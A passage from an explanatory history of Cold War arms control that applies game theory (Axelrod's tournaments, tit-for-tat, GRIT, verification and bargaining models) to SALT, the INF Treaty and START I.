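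Some American officials were content with that. *Negotiating Primacy*, a history of the superpowers' strategic arms talks, describes a split inside the Nixon administration. Gerard Smith, who led the delegation, and William Rogers, the secretary of state, wanted to limit both MIRVs and missile defences so that each country would stay vulnerable to retaliation. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, wanted to preserve as much as possible of the American lead in both. An American briefing paper from the month of the signing, *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), described the gap as a benefit, since MIRVs would double the effective size of the Minuteman force, from about 1,100 warheads to 2,100, and the United States had no plans for more land-based launchers anyway. The paper credited the accords with stopping Soviet programmes already under way, but conceded that Moscow might not have intended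 to exceed its present numbers.

The competition moved to warheads. *Negotiating Primacy* dates the first American MIRVs to 1970 on land and 1971 at sea. The Soviet Union followed in 1974 on land and 1979 at sea. Schelling recognised that the limit on launchers made matters worse, because it held down the number of targets while the number of warheads aimed at them grew. If an attacker needed two warheads for each silo, destroying all 1,054 American silos would have taken 2,108 warheads, more than the 1,618 Soviet ICBMs could have carried with one each. With four on each missile, 527 missiles would have been enough, leaving over a thousand in reserve.

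That calculation assumes accurate warheads. Soviet designers struggled to produce them, but American officials did not know this. The Soviet force was in fact more exposed than the American one. By American estimates, in 1980 the Soviet Union had 75 per cent of its strategic warheads on ICBMs, mostly in fixed silos, and 20 per cent on submarines, which are hard to find. The United States had 24 per cent on ICBMs and 50 per cent on submarines.

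### Axelrod's tournaments

No court could enforce the 1972 limits, so they would hold only if each government expected to lose more than it gained by breaking them. The theory of repeated games describes how such an expectation can arise. In these games, each player can respond in later rounds to what the other does now. Nash's argument for constant defection depended on the players knowing which round would be the last, and the superpowers' rivalry had no known last round.

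Around 1980 Robert Axelrod, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, held a tournament to find out which strategy does best in such a game. He asked game theorists for computer programs that would play the Prisoner's Dilemma against one another. In each round, a program scored 5 for defecting alone, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone. Fourteen people entered. Each program played 200 rounds against every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random, and Axelrod ran the contest five times.

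The winner was tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other side's last move. Anatol Rapoport submitted it, and it was the shortest program in the contest. Axelrod (1984) reported in *The Evolution of Cooperation* that it averaged 504 points a match. Unbroken mutual cooperation would have earned each side 600, and unbroken mutual defection 200. The eight programs that never defected first took the top eight places, with averages of 472 or more. The best of the others averaged 401.

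Axelrod published these results and invited people to enter a second tournament. He received 62 entries from six countries. He left the length of the matches uncertain so that nobody could plan to defect in the last round. Rapoport entered tit-for-tat again and won again (Simpson 2018, *Game Theory and Peace Research*). Only one of the top fifteen programs was ever the first to defect.

Tit-for-tat cannot outscore its opponent in any single match, because it never defects more often than the opponent does. It won on total points by getting other programs to cooperate, while the exploitative programs lowered one another's scores. This result was attractive for arms control because it meant that a government could do well without doing better than its rival.

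But the ranking depended on which programs entered. A more patient program, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament if anyone had submitted it. The biologist John Maynard Smith entered it in the second and came twenty-fourth, because some of the new programs exploited its patience. In *Inducible Games*, Brams and Kilgour (2012) report a consensus, after three decades of such research, that no strategy is best in all situations.

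### How much the future has to matter

Axelrod also proved when tit-for-tat is stable, meaning that a player who faces it cannot gain by using any other strategy. This depends on the discount factor *d*, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a player values the next round relative to this one. Steady cooperation is worth 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + …, which equals 3/(1 − *d*).

A player could instead defect in every round, getting 5 once and then 1 forever, which is worth 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Steady cooperation is at least as good if *d* is at least (T − R)/(T − P), which is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or one half.

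A cleverer player might alternate between defecting and cooperating, accepting a round of punishment after each defection. This brings payoffs of 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, worth 5/(1 − *d*²) in total. Steady cooperation matches that only if *d* is at least (T − R)/(R − S), which is (5 − 3)/(3 − 0), or 2/3. Axelrod showed that if neither of these two alternatives does better than cooperating, no other strategy does. Tit-for-tat is therefore stable if the discount factor is at least the larger of the two fractions, which is 2/3 with these payoffs.

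The discount factor can also stand for the chance that there will be another round. A chance of two thirds means that the game lasts three rounds on average, and that condition seems easy to meet for two governments that expected to be rivals for decades. But O'Neill doubts that repeated play suits international crises, since the issues differ from one crisis to the next and officials change. A nuclear war could not be repeated. Repetition is more plausible for decisions about weapons, which governments make in every budget.

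Permanent defection is also stable, however much the players care about the future. A player who cooperates with a rival that always defects gets 0 instead of 1 and does not change the rival's behaviour. In a large population, a few cooperators can still do well by dealing with one another. If *d* is 0.9, players of tit-for-tat outperform a population of constant defectors once about 5 per cent of their games are among themselves. The two superpowers had no other cooperators to deal with, so repetition gave them something close to a Stag Hunt, in which restraint could last once both expected it but might never begin.

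### Late and mistaken evidence

Axelrod's condition applies when each player sees the other's move at once, but a government might hide a forbidden weapon for years. Suppose that cheating goes unseen for *k* rounds and then ends cooperation for good. The cheater gets 5 in each of those rounds and 1 in every later round, for a total value of (5 − 4*d*ᵏ)/(1 − *d*). Honest restraint is worth 3/(1 − *d*), so it is at least as good only if *d*ᵏ is at least one half.

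| Rounds of unseen cheating | Smallest discount factor that sustains restraint |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.93 |

If a round is a year and a government's discount factor is 0.8, the threat of retaliation can deter cheating that would stay hidden for three years but not for four. Reconnaissance satellites mattered because they shortened the time that cheating could stay hidden. In 1978 Jimmy Carter became the first president to acknowledge them publicly, and said they made "an immense contribution" to security by monitoring arms control agreements. The satellites were far better at finding new silos than at counting the warheads inside a missile.

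Evidence can also be wrong, a problem that Steven Brams, Morton Davis and Philip Straffin addressed in their 1979 paper "The Geometry of the Arms Race". In the version that Brams and Kilgour analyse, two players face the Prisoner's Dilemma once, and one of them receives an intelligence report on what the other is about to do. That player promises to cooperate if the report predicts cooperation and to defect otherwise.

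Let *p* be the chance that the report is right. If the other player cooperates, it expects 3*p*, because a mistaken report leaves it with 0. If it defects, it expects *p* + 5(1 − *p*), or 5 − 4*p*. Cooperation is better only if *p* is greater than 5/7, or about 71 per cent. Brams and Kilgour's general formula for this threshold is (T − S)/[(T − S) + (R − P)]. If mutual restraint were worth 3 and mutual arming 2.9, the reports would have to be right 98 per cent of the time.

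False alarms and missed violations can occur at different rates. With these payoffs, reports that never accuse an innocent player need to catch only half of all cheating. The player who receives the reports gains from a false alarm, because it gets 5 by defecting against a cooperator, so it has little reason to make its intelligence much more accurate than the threshold requires. Because the game is played only once, that player would also do better to defect after a favourable report, so the model works only if the other player believes its promise to cooperate in that case.

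In a repeated game, a single mistake can keep causing damage. Suppose A and B both play tit-for-tat and have been cooperating, until A mistakes one cooperative move for a defection. A retaliates, B copies the retaliation in the next round, and they keep taking turns to defect. Each averages 2.5 points instead of 3. Another mistake could restore cooperation or lead to mutual defection, where both get 1. If mistakes keep happening at a steady rate, however low, the players eventually spend equal time in all four cells of the table and average 2.25.

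One remedy is to forgive some defections. A player who defects once against tit-for-tat gains 2 points, but loses 3 in the next round if the player goes back to cooperating while the rival retaliates. If future rounds count almost as much as the present one, retaliating two thirds of the time is enough to cancel the gain. A player can therefore forgive up to a third of apparent defections, which gives a run of mutual retaliation a chance to stop.

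Governments may also misread each other in a consistent direction. In *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control*, Downs and Rocke (1987) studied what happens when one state tries to change another's behaviour through its own actions instead of talks. They mention a suggestion by the physicist Richard Garwin that the United States temporarily halve its forces by sending half its submarines to the Antarctic, piling 20 metres of earth over half its Minuteman silos and mothballing half its strategic bombers. The United States would invite the Soviet Union to follow within six weeks.

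Downs and Rocke's computer simulation began with two states building weapons at the rate that suited each best whatever the other did. One of them, A, then considered a gesture of restraint without knowing how B would respond. B might match A's moves, continue its build-up regardless, or reciprocate cautiously by going about halfway. If both had been adding six weapons a turn and A added only two, a cautious B would add four. But if A overestimated B's additions by two, it would see six, the same number as before, and conclude that its gesture had failed. Downs and Rocke built a bias into how the states read each other's moves and found that a larger bias made tacit bargaining almost impossible. They thought assuming a smaller one would be "historically naive".

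Forgiveness can help with misread moves, but not with every kind of suspicion. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (2025) separates three problems with examples from ancient Greece. Sparta would mistrust Athens if it was unsure whether Athenian leaders wanted to dominate the Peloponnese. It would misperceive a move if a junior Athenian commander acted more aggressively than those leaders wished. The two would misunderstand each other if Sparta saw a naval build-up as aggression, while Athens meant it to affirm the status quo and assumed that Sparta knew this. Better surveillance does not help in the last case, because both sides already see the ships clearly.

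### Which game were the superpowers playing?

The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma became popular among political scientists in the 1980s partly because it bore on a dispute they already had. Realists held that states without a common government could hardly cooperate, and Axelrod's work suggested that they could. But the theory applies to a given arms race only if both sides prefer mutual restraint to mutual arming, and several researchers set out to test whether they did.

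In 1988 Steven Weber used Axelrod's approach to examine restraint on missile defences, MIRVs and anti-satellite weapons. The superpowers limited missile defences by treaty but failed to restrain MIRVs. They reached no treaty on anti-satellite weapons, although the Soviet Union announced in 1983 that it would not be the first to put them into space. The same two governments made all these decisions, in overlapping periods and with the same prospect of dealing with each other for decades. That prospect alone therefore cannot explain why restraint succeeded in one case and failed in another.

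Differences in detection and payoffs can explain more. A missile defence needs large radars that take years to build and are visible from space, so cheating would not have stayed hidden for long. Once a MIRV worked, a country could stop testing it and put it on missiles out of sight. The United States also led in MIRVs and expected to benefit from its lead, at least for a time. With anti-satellite weapons, each side had satellites of its own that the other could attack in return. As an example of how cooperation theorists reasoned, *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) gives the implicit threat that if you shoot down our spy satellites, we will shoot down yours.

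An earlier negotiation raises a more basic doubt about whether both sides wanted a treaty. By May 1955 the United States and the Soviet Union were close to agreement on the main terms of disarmament, yet the talks failed. Evangelista (1990), in *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, examined declassified American documents and concluded that the United States did not favour an agreement at the time. If so, the talks only resembled a Prisoner's Dilemma in which fear of cheating prevented a bargain that both sides wanted.

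He called the game Deadlock. A player in this game prefers mutual arming to mutual restraint, so it has no reason to give up the first for the second. Axelrod's condition shows why patience does not help. If we swap the payoffs so that mutual restraint is worth 1 and mutual arming 3, (T − R)/(T − P) becomes (5 − 1)/(5 − 3), or 2, which is higher than any discount factor can be.

Evangelista's evidence also shows how hard it is to tell the games apart from outside. The secretary of defence, Charles Wilson, wrote a memorandum about disarmament in June 1955. American officials refused to release much of it in 1982, and Evangelista obtained the full text only in July 1989. A scholar with only the public proposals of 1955 could reasonably have concluded that both governments wanted a treaty. Evangelista also criticised tit-for-tat for treating each state as a single player, which ignores the domestic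 pressures for more weapons. If those pressures determine what a government wants, a rival's concessions will change its behaviour only by changing the balance between factions at home.

Plous's surveys had suggested more interest in mutual restraint than the Prisoner's Dilemma assumes, but Evangelista found less. O'Neill reports that Plous sent questionnaires to every US senator and to the Soviet Politburo, and got answers from 32 senators and none from the Politburo. O'Neill also found it implausible that either side would choose whether to cut its arsenal without knowing what the other had done, as the questionnaire's matrix implied.

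In an experiment, Plous had people play either a Prisoner's Dilemma or a Perceptual Dilemma, in which each side wrongly thinks the other wants to arm alone. A strategy that maintained the status quo kept people competing in both games. A strategy of disarmament initiatives produced significantly more cooperation in the Perceptual Dilemma. This result supports his claim that the right policy depends on which game the rivals are in, but it cannot show which game the superpowers were in. The documents from 1955 give reason for caution about politicians' stated preferences, since American officials were then negotiating publicly for an agreement their government did not want.

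### Bargaining and the breakdown of the talks

Most of this work examined whether states would keep an agreement, with less on how they would reach one. Fearon argued that these are different problems and that a payoff table with two moves for each side describes reaching an agreement badly. An arms treaty can be written in many ways, and both sides may prefer any of several versions to no treaty at all but disagree about which is best. They have to settle that disagreement, usually by making offers or holding out, before they have anything to enforce. Keeping the treaty afterwards resembles a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

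A long future helps with enforcement, but Fearon's model shows that it can also delay agreement. For example, one possible treaty might give A 3.5 points a round and B 2.5, while another does the reverse, and each side gets 1 point for every round without a treaty. If A holds out for one more round instead of accepting the treaty that favors B, it loses 1.5 points. If B then gives in, A gains an extra point in every later round.

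With a discount factor of 0.5, that stream of extra points is worth only 1, so A should settle even if it is certain that B would give in next time. At two thirds, where tit-for-tat becomes stable, the stream is worth 2, and A should hold out if it thinks B's chance of giving in is above three quarters. At 0.9 the stream is worth 9, and a chance of one in six is enough. B can reason the same way, so two patient governments that would comply with either treaty may go for years without signing one.

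The talks on a second agreement, SALT II, lasted from 1972 to 1979. By then American officials worried less about the number of Soviet missiles than about their throw-weight, the payload a missile can carry, which limits how many warheads fit on it. Under three presidents, they gave priority to limiting throw-weight. *Negotiating Primacy* traces how the meaning of strategic stability changed during this period. Schelling and Halperin had wanted both sides' retaliatory forces to be safe. In a widely read article, Paul Nitze, a former deputy secretary of defence, used "stability" to discuss the danger that heavy Soviet missiles posed to American silos, and warned of a "one-sided instability". The argument now largely left out American submarines and the threat to Soviet silos.

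Fearon's theory suggests that a temporary agreement should be easier to reach than a lasting one, because less depends on the terms. The Interim Agreement fits this, since it allowed the Soviet Union more launchers than the United States, but only for five years. The ABM Treaty, signed the same day, fits less well because it had no end date. The two governments may have disagreed less about its limits, which were the same for both.

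Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979. It set equal ceilings on missiles and bombers and for the first time limited the number of missiles with MIRVs. In January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate to put off its vote on the treaty, and the vote never took place. His administration meanwhile planned new weapons, including the MX, an ICBM that could carry ten warheads and destroy Soviet silos. Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, called the MX stabilising because a protected base would help it survive an attack. Brown also argued that it would force Moscow to spend money on protecting its silos instead of on more dangerous programmes.

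Ronald Reagan took office in 1981 committed to competing with the Soviet Union in every area. He enlarged the military build-up and in March 1983 announced research on a defence against ballistic missiles. New talks on strategic weapons had opened in 1982 but made little progress. In November 1983, as American missiles began to arrive in Western Europe, Soviet negotiators walked out of separate talks on intermediate-range weapons, and in December they declined to set a date for resuming the strategic talks. *The Evolution of Cooperation* came out in 1984, too late to influence the 1972 accords and while the superpowers were not negotiating about nuclear arms.

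In 1985 SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, observed that no bilateral arms control treaty between the superpowers had entered into force since 1972. It blamed the Senate and both presidents. Yet Reagan had denounced SALT II as a candidate and then, as president, had publicly promised not to undercut its limits as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint.

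## From Soviet unilateral steps to the INF Treaty, 1985 to 1987

The talks that Soviet negotiators left in November 1983 were about missiles that could cross Europe but not the Atlantic. In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union had begun to replace its older missiles of this kind with the SS-20, which carried three warheads instead of one and was hard to find because it was launched from a vehicle. The SS-20 had a range of about 5,000 kilometres. SALT II did not cover it because the treaty counted land-based missiles as intercontinental only if their range exceeded 5,500 kilometres.

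American officials did not find the SS-20 especially threatening, because their long-range weapons could already answer it. West Germany's chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, was more worried, and warned in 1977 that the Soviet advantage in Europe was growing just as SALT II was about to establish equality in long-range weapons. According to *The Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces* (Bohlen, Burns and colleagues, 2012), NATO decided in December 1979 to prepare 572 single-warhead American missiles for Western Europe while offering to negotiate limits on both sides. There would be 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles, all in West Germany, and 464 cruise missiles, which are slower and fly low.

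In November 1981 President Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which the United States would cancel its deployment if the Soviet Union dismantled all its intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF), including those in Asia. Some of the plan's supporters in Washington wanted that outcome, while others apparently backed the plan because they expected Moscow to refuse. The Soviet Union offered instead to limit each side to 300 missiles and aircraft in Europe by 1990. This offer counted British and French weapons on the Western side, which left no room for the new American missiles.

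In mid-1982 the two chief negotiators, Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky, discussed a compromise during a walk in the woods. Each side would have 75 launchers in Europe, with four cruise missiles on each American launcher and a single SS-20 on each Soviet one. The United States would have 300 warheads to the Soviet Union's 225, but would give up the faster Pershing II. Neither government supported the idea. Bohlen and colleagues think Moscow was hoping that protesters in Western Europe would stop the American deployment. If so, it had no reason to make concessions. The protests did not stop the deployment, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks as the missiles arrived.

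### Osgood's way out of a deadlock

Once two tit-for-tat players both defect, they will keep defecting. In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction, or GRIT, as a way out for the superpowers. GRIT has since spread well beyond arms control, and eCampusOntario's *Conflict Management Strategies for Groups and Teams* recommends it for disputes at work.

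Under GRIT, one government announces that it wants to reduce tension and then takes a series of small conciliatory steps on a published schedule. It makes each step easy to check and invites the rival to respond, but continues for a time even without a response. If the rival reciprocates, the next steps can be larger. If the rival tries to take advantage, the government retaliates to the same degree and then returns to conciliation. It always keeps enough nuclear weapons to retaliate against an attack, so that no step puts its survival at risk.

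Tit-for-tat stops cooperating after a single defection, whereas a player following GRIT accepts several rounds of loss in the hope of changing what the rival expects. Under the payoffs from Axelrod's tournaments, two rivals stuck in mutual defection get 1 point each per round. Suppose one of them cooperates alone for three rounds, getting 0 each time. If the attempt succeeds, both then cooperate and get 3 points each per round; otherwise, both go back to defecting.

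With a discount factor of 0.9, the three rounds bring a loss of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 points, and success is worth 14.58 points. The attempt is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 19 per cent. If smaller steps lost only a tenth as many points and could still bring the same result, a 2 per cent chance would be enough. At a discount factor of 0.5, however, the original attempt would lose points even if success were certain.

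A government that announces what it will do, and when, also makes its restraint harder to misread. Misreading was the problem in Downs and Rocke's simulation.

The usual historical example of GRIT began in June 1963, when President John F. Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries also refrained. Khrushchev welcomed the speech and said he would halt production of strategic bombers, and the partial test ban followed in August. But the two governments had been negotiating about tests for years, so it is hard to know how much the gestures contributed to the ban.

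Svenn Lindskold, another American psychologist, tested Osgood's ideas in the laboratory. In a 1978 experiment, individuals and small groups played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent whose moves the experimenters controlled. Participants cooperated more when the opponent followed GRIT than when it played tit-for-tat, competed, or cooperated half the time. Across his experiments and those he reviewed, announcing an intention to cooperate raised cooperation, and repeated conciliatory acts built trust. Initiators were also less likely to be exploited when they had as much power as their opponents. The participants were mostly students playing for small stakes. Unlike national leaders, they did not have to persuade generals or allies, or risk losing a war by trusting the wrong opponent.

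### Soviet offers and American replies, 1985 to 1986

Mikhail Gorbachev became the Soviet leader in March 1985, the month the INF talks resumed alongside talks on strategic weapons and missile defence. In August he stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The moratorium was close to what Osgood had recommended, since it was public, ran for a stated period and was fairly easy to check with seismographs. The Reagan administration declined, saying it needed tests to keep American weapons reliable and to develop new ones, and that the Soviet Union had just completed a series of its own. Gorbachev extended the moratorium several times while American tests continued, and the Soviet Union resumed testing on 26 February 1987.

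In October 1985 Gorbachev dropped the demand for compensation for British and French nuclear weapons and offered to reduce the SS-20s in Europe to 243. In January 1986 he proposed to abolish all nuclear weapons by the end of the century. The first stage would halve strategic weapons and remove intermediate-range missiles from Europe.

The abolition plan came from the Soviet General Staff. Savranskaya and Blanton report in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* that its drafters thought the United States was very unlikely to accept it but saw it as useful propaganda. If the United States did accept, the Soviet advantage in conventional forces would count for more. Some Americans had backed the zero option for much the same reason, believing that Moscow would reject it. Gorbachev took the plan more seriously. According to his spokesman, Andrei Grachev, adopting a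 programme that his own generals had written also trapped them into supporting deep cuts.

Reagan wrote in his diary that a refusal would be hard to explain. Most of his officials and most allied governments opposed abolition, and his formal reply in February dealt only with intermediate-range missiles.

The two sides made more progress on inspection. In September 1986, 35 states, including both superpowers, signed an agreement in Stockholm on military exercises in Europe. Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (1993), an official American history, sets out its terms. A state had to give 42 days' notice of an exercise involving more than 17,000 troops and invite the others to observe. Any signatory could also demand an inspection by a team of four officers, and the host could not refuse. Only five such inspections took place in 1987, one of them by the United States. But the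 United States had been asking for on-site inspection for more than thirty years, and Moscow had now accepted it on its own territory under rules that applied equally to NATO.

Reagan and Gorbachev met in Reykjavik, Iceland, in October 1986. They agreed that each side could keep 100 intermediate-range warheads worldwide but none in Europe, and Gorbachev accepted intrusive inspection in principle. They also discussed halving their strategic weapons and eventually eliminating all nuclear weapons. However, Gorbachev had made all of this conditional on limits to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the missile-defence research that Reagan had announced in 1983. He wanted to confine its testing to laboratories for ten years. Reagan refused, and the summit ended without a deal, even on the missiles in Europe.

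Gorbachev feared that SDI would lead to weapons that could attack from space. Reagan insisted that it was defensive and offered to share the technology. By Jervis's reasoning, a shield could be dangerous even if Reagan was sincere.

### Untying the package

On 25 February 1987 Alexander Yakovlev, one of Gorbachev's closest advisers, urged him in a memorandum to separate the INF issue from the rest of the package. According to the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019), a collection of declassified documents, Yakovlev argued mainly that Reagan had less than two years left in office and had been weakened by a scandal over secret arms sales to Iran, so Moscow would need a major initiative to get any agreement from him in time.

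The Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, met the next day, as Soviet testing resumed. The National Security Archive's *On Soviet-American Relations and Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Armaments* (1987) records the discussion. Yegor Ligachev, a senior member, argued that cutting the missiles would win over public opinion without weakening Soviet defence. Gorbachev agreed that they needed to offset the damage from the end of the moratorium. When the defence minister, Sergei Sokolov, brought up British and French missiles, Gorbachev replied that there would be no war with Britain or France. The Politburo decided to "untie the package", and Gorbachev announced the decision on 28 February.

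Savranskaya and Blanton think the concession became easier because Gorbachev's fear of SDI had faded, partly under the influence of Soviet scientists who doubted it would work. His fear may have lessened, but at this meeting he still said that Moscow needed the SS-20s to delay SDI, and he accused the Americans of playing for time to develop it.

American negotiators presented a draft treaty on 4 March, based on the ceiling of 100 warheads. In April the secretary of state, George Shultz, went to Moscow and pressed for limits on shorter-range missiles as well. Gorbachev agreed, and also gave up the Oka, or SS-23, a new missile that Soviet officials said could fly only 400 kilometres. Shultz had warned that the United States would otherwise deploy similar missiles in Europe. The chief of the General Staff, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, joined the meeting only after this discussion.

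Sokolov called the concession a "state crime". In May a young West German landed a light aircraft in central Moscow, which gave Gorbachev an opportunity to replace Sokolov. Documents that surfaced later weaken the military's complaint. A paper for a meeting of senior Soviet officials in October 1987 put the actual range of a modified Oka at up to 600 kilometres and recommended not telling the Americans.

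NATO accepted the elimination of shorter-range missiles in June, and in July Gorbachev gave up the 100 warheads that each side would have kept under the Reykjavik terms. The remaining obstacle was West Germany's 72 shorter-range Pershing IA launchers, because Washington refused to include an ally's missiles in a treaty between the superpowers. The treaty therefore depended on a parallel pledge from West Germany, which was not a party to it. In August Chancellor Helmut Kohl promised to scrap the missiles once the Soviet and American ones had gone.

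### The treaty's terms

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether they carried nuclear or conventional warheads. Missiles launched from ships and aircraft remained legal. The treaty came into force in June 1988 and gave the two governments three years to destroy the banned missiles and their launchers. It lasted until the United States withdrew in 2019.

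| | Soviet missiles destroyed | American missiles destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| **Intermediate range (1,000 to 5,500 km)** | 889 | 677 |
| **Shorter range (500 to 1,000 km)** | 957 | 169 |
| **Total** | 1,846 | 846 |

More than two thirds of the 2,692 missiles were Soviet. Each of the 654 Soviet SS-20s could carry three warheads and the other missiles carried one, so the imbalance in warheads was larger, at about 3,150 Soviet to 846 American. Richter explains in *Implementing the INF-Treaty* that the schedule gave both sides equal limits at the end of each phase, so the side with more missiles had to destroy them faster. Crews removed the nuclear warheads and guidance parts, which each country could keep, and then crushed, burned or blew up the missiles.

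The rules for inspection were much more extensive than those agreed at Stockholm.

| Inspection | Purpose | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline** | Compare each site with the numbers declared for it | July and August 1988 |
| **Elimination** | Watch or confirm the destruction of missiles and launchers | Until mid-1991 |
| **Close-out** | Confirm that a base or depot had stopped all banned activity | Within 60 days of its scheduled closure |
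| **Short-notice** | Check a declared site, including one that had closed | 20 a year for three years, then 15 for five years and 10 for five |
| **Factory gate** | Check what left one missile plant in each country | Continuously, for up to 13 years |

A short-notice inspection team of up to ten people could fly in after giving 16 hours' notice, without saying which site it would inspect. It named the site between 4 and 24 hours after landing. The host country then had one hour to stop any vehicle from leaving the site with missiles or launchers, and nine hours to get the inspectors there.

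Twenty inspections a year, on top of those that monitored destruction, was far more than the handful over which the test-ban talks had stalled in 1963. If American inspectors had picked at random among about 130 Soviet sites, each site would have had roughly a 15 per cent chance of a visit in a year. In the inspection game, that is enough to deter cheating if the loss from being caught is at least five and a half times the gain from cheating. This assumes that inspectors always detect a violation at a site they visit. They had no right to search undeclared sites, so satellites had to cover those.

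### Why zero was easier to verify than 100

In March 1987, when the plan still allowed each side 100 warheads, American negotiators had asked for far more access. NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. seeks on-site policing of N-missiles pact* reported a demand for "a permanent presence" at key installations. Inspectors would have had to follow new missiles from the factory to their bases to make sure the total stayed within the limit.

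The United States reduced its verification demands in August, after Gorbachev had accepted a complete ban. "It is easier to detect cheating if there are no missiles around, obviously," a spokesman for the American delegation said in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Trims Verification Plan for Missile Treaty*. Any missile found under a ban is evidence of a violation, whereas one found under a ceiling may be among those allowed.

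Suppose a country hides 20 missiles and the other side has a 5 per cent chance of spotting each one in a given year. Under a ban, seeing even one would reveal the violation, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. If the treaty allowed 100 missiles and the country had 120, the other side would expect to see six in a year at the same rate, but would have to account for 101 to prove a violation. A ban also ends the legal flight tests, training and repairs that could conceal illegal ones.

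American officials had another reason to ask for less inspection. Now that Gorbachev favoured strict inspection, the American defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, worried about spying, particularly that Soviet inspectors would acquire American technology. European governments also had doubts about inspections on their territory.

The August plan had dropped inspectors at missile factories, but the final treaty brought them back. In the last weeks of the talks, it emerged that the first stage of the banned SS-20 was virtually identical to that of the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that remained legal. The same factory, at Votkinsk in Russia, made both missiles, and inspectors could not verify the ban unless they could tell them apart.

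The solution was to station up to 30 American inspectors at Votkinsk. Every vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile had to leave by one gate, where the inspectors could weigh, measure and X-ray its load. They could also have missile containers opened up to eight times a year. Soviet inspectors had the same rights at a former Pershing II rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah.

The INF Treaty was therefore a fairly easy test of on-site inspection. *To Catch a Treaty Cheater*, a January 1988 opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, warned that the treaty might give "unwarranted confidence" in the method, because the treaty eliminated a whole class of weapons that had little military importance. The next treaty would have to limit strategic weapons without eliminating them.

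### What the leaders wanted

Gorbachev gave up more missiles than Reagan, but he had reasons to think the exchange was worthwhile. He described the Pershing II as "a gun pressed to our temple", because he believed it could reach Moscow within minutes. American officials denied that it had the range. The SS-20s were less valuable to him, since Soviet strategic weapons could also deter Britain, France and China. He thought the arms race was dangerous and a burden on the Soviet economy, and he wanted better relations with the West while he carried out reforms at home. He also saw the treaty as a step towards halving strategic weapons before Reagan left office.

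Gorbachev pursued arms control while still seeing the United States as a rival. At the Politburo meeting in February 1987, he said that competition between the two countries would continue in any case, and that the Soviet Union was "doomed" to do business with the United States.

Reagan had disliked nuclear weapons for years. When the Soviet Union accepted his zero option, he overruled advisers who no longer wanted it. Others in his administration thought nuclear cuts would favour the United States. In January 1986 Shultz told colleagues that the Soviet Union was "a superpower only because it is a nuclear and ballistic missile superpower".

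Bohlen and colleagues give much of the credit to NATO's deployment, because Moscow began to drop its demands only after the missiles had arrived. But the change took almost two years and a new leader, and they accept that the talks might have gone very differently if one of Gorbachev's predecessors had stayed in power. Savranskaya and Blanton put more weight on what Gorbachev learned from his advisers and from meeting Western leaders, and on the trust that grew between the two sides. *Negotiating Primacy* argues that Washington kept competing for advantage throughout the 1980s under cover of cooperation.

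GRIT fits only some of these events. The test moratorium followed Osgood's advice closely, but the United States did not stop testing in return. The later Soviet concessions brought results, but Gorbachev made most of them as offers in a negotiation, and several met demands the United States had made since 1981. They may have worked because they changed what American leaders believed about him, or simply because they gave Washington what it had asked for. The available records are not enough to determine which explanation is right, and those of the Soviet General Staff remain closed.

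## Deep cuts by treaty and by parallel pledge, 1988 to 1996

Reagan left office in January 1989 without the strategic weapons treaty that Gorbachev had wanted. One obstacle was SDI, but that autumn the Soviet government stopped requiring limits on it as a condition for a treaty. Reagan's successor, George H. W. Bush, signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) with Gorbachev in Moscow on 31 July 1991.

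Under the INF Treaty, any banned missile was evidence of cheating. START I left each country with thousands of legal warheads, so the two governments needed rules for counting them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text* lists nine documents that accompany the main text, on matters such as definitions, inspections and how to destroy a launcher. Less than two months after START I was signed, Bush announced large cuts, without a treaty, in another group of weapons, and Gorbachev replied with similar cuts eight days later.

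### What START I limited

The treaty set the same limits for both countries on ICBMs, submarine-launched missiles, heavy bombers and the warheads they carried. According to the text in the U.S. Department of State's *START Treaty*, each side had seven years to reach the final limits and had to meet interim ones on the way.

| | After three years | After five years | After seven years |
|---|---|---|---|
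| **Missiles and heavy bombers** | 2,100 | 1,900 | 1,600 |
| **Counted warheads, all types** | 9,150 | 7,950 | 6,000 |
| **Counted warheads on missiles** | 8,050 | 6,750 | 4,900 |

Of the 4,900 warheads on missiles, no more than 1,100 could be on mobile ICBMs and no more than 1,540 on heavy ICBMs. The total throw-weight of each side's missiles could not exceed 3,600 tonnes.

NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear risks, defines a heavy ICBM as one that weighs more than 106 tonnes at launch or has a throw-weight above 4,350 kilograms. Only the Soviet Union had such missiles, the SS-18s, which carried ten warheads each and had worried American officials since the 1970s. In a side letter recorded in PNND's *START I Treaty*, the Soviet Union promised to eliminate 22 SS-18 launchers a year for seven years, a total of 154, or half of the force.

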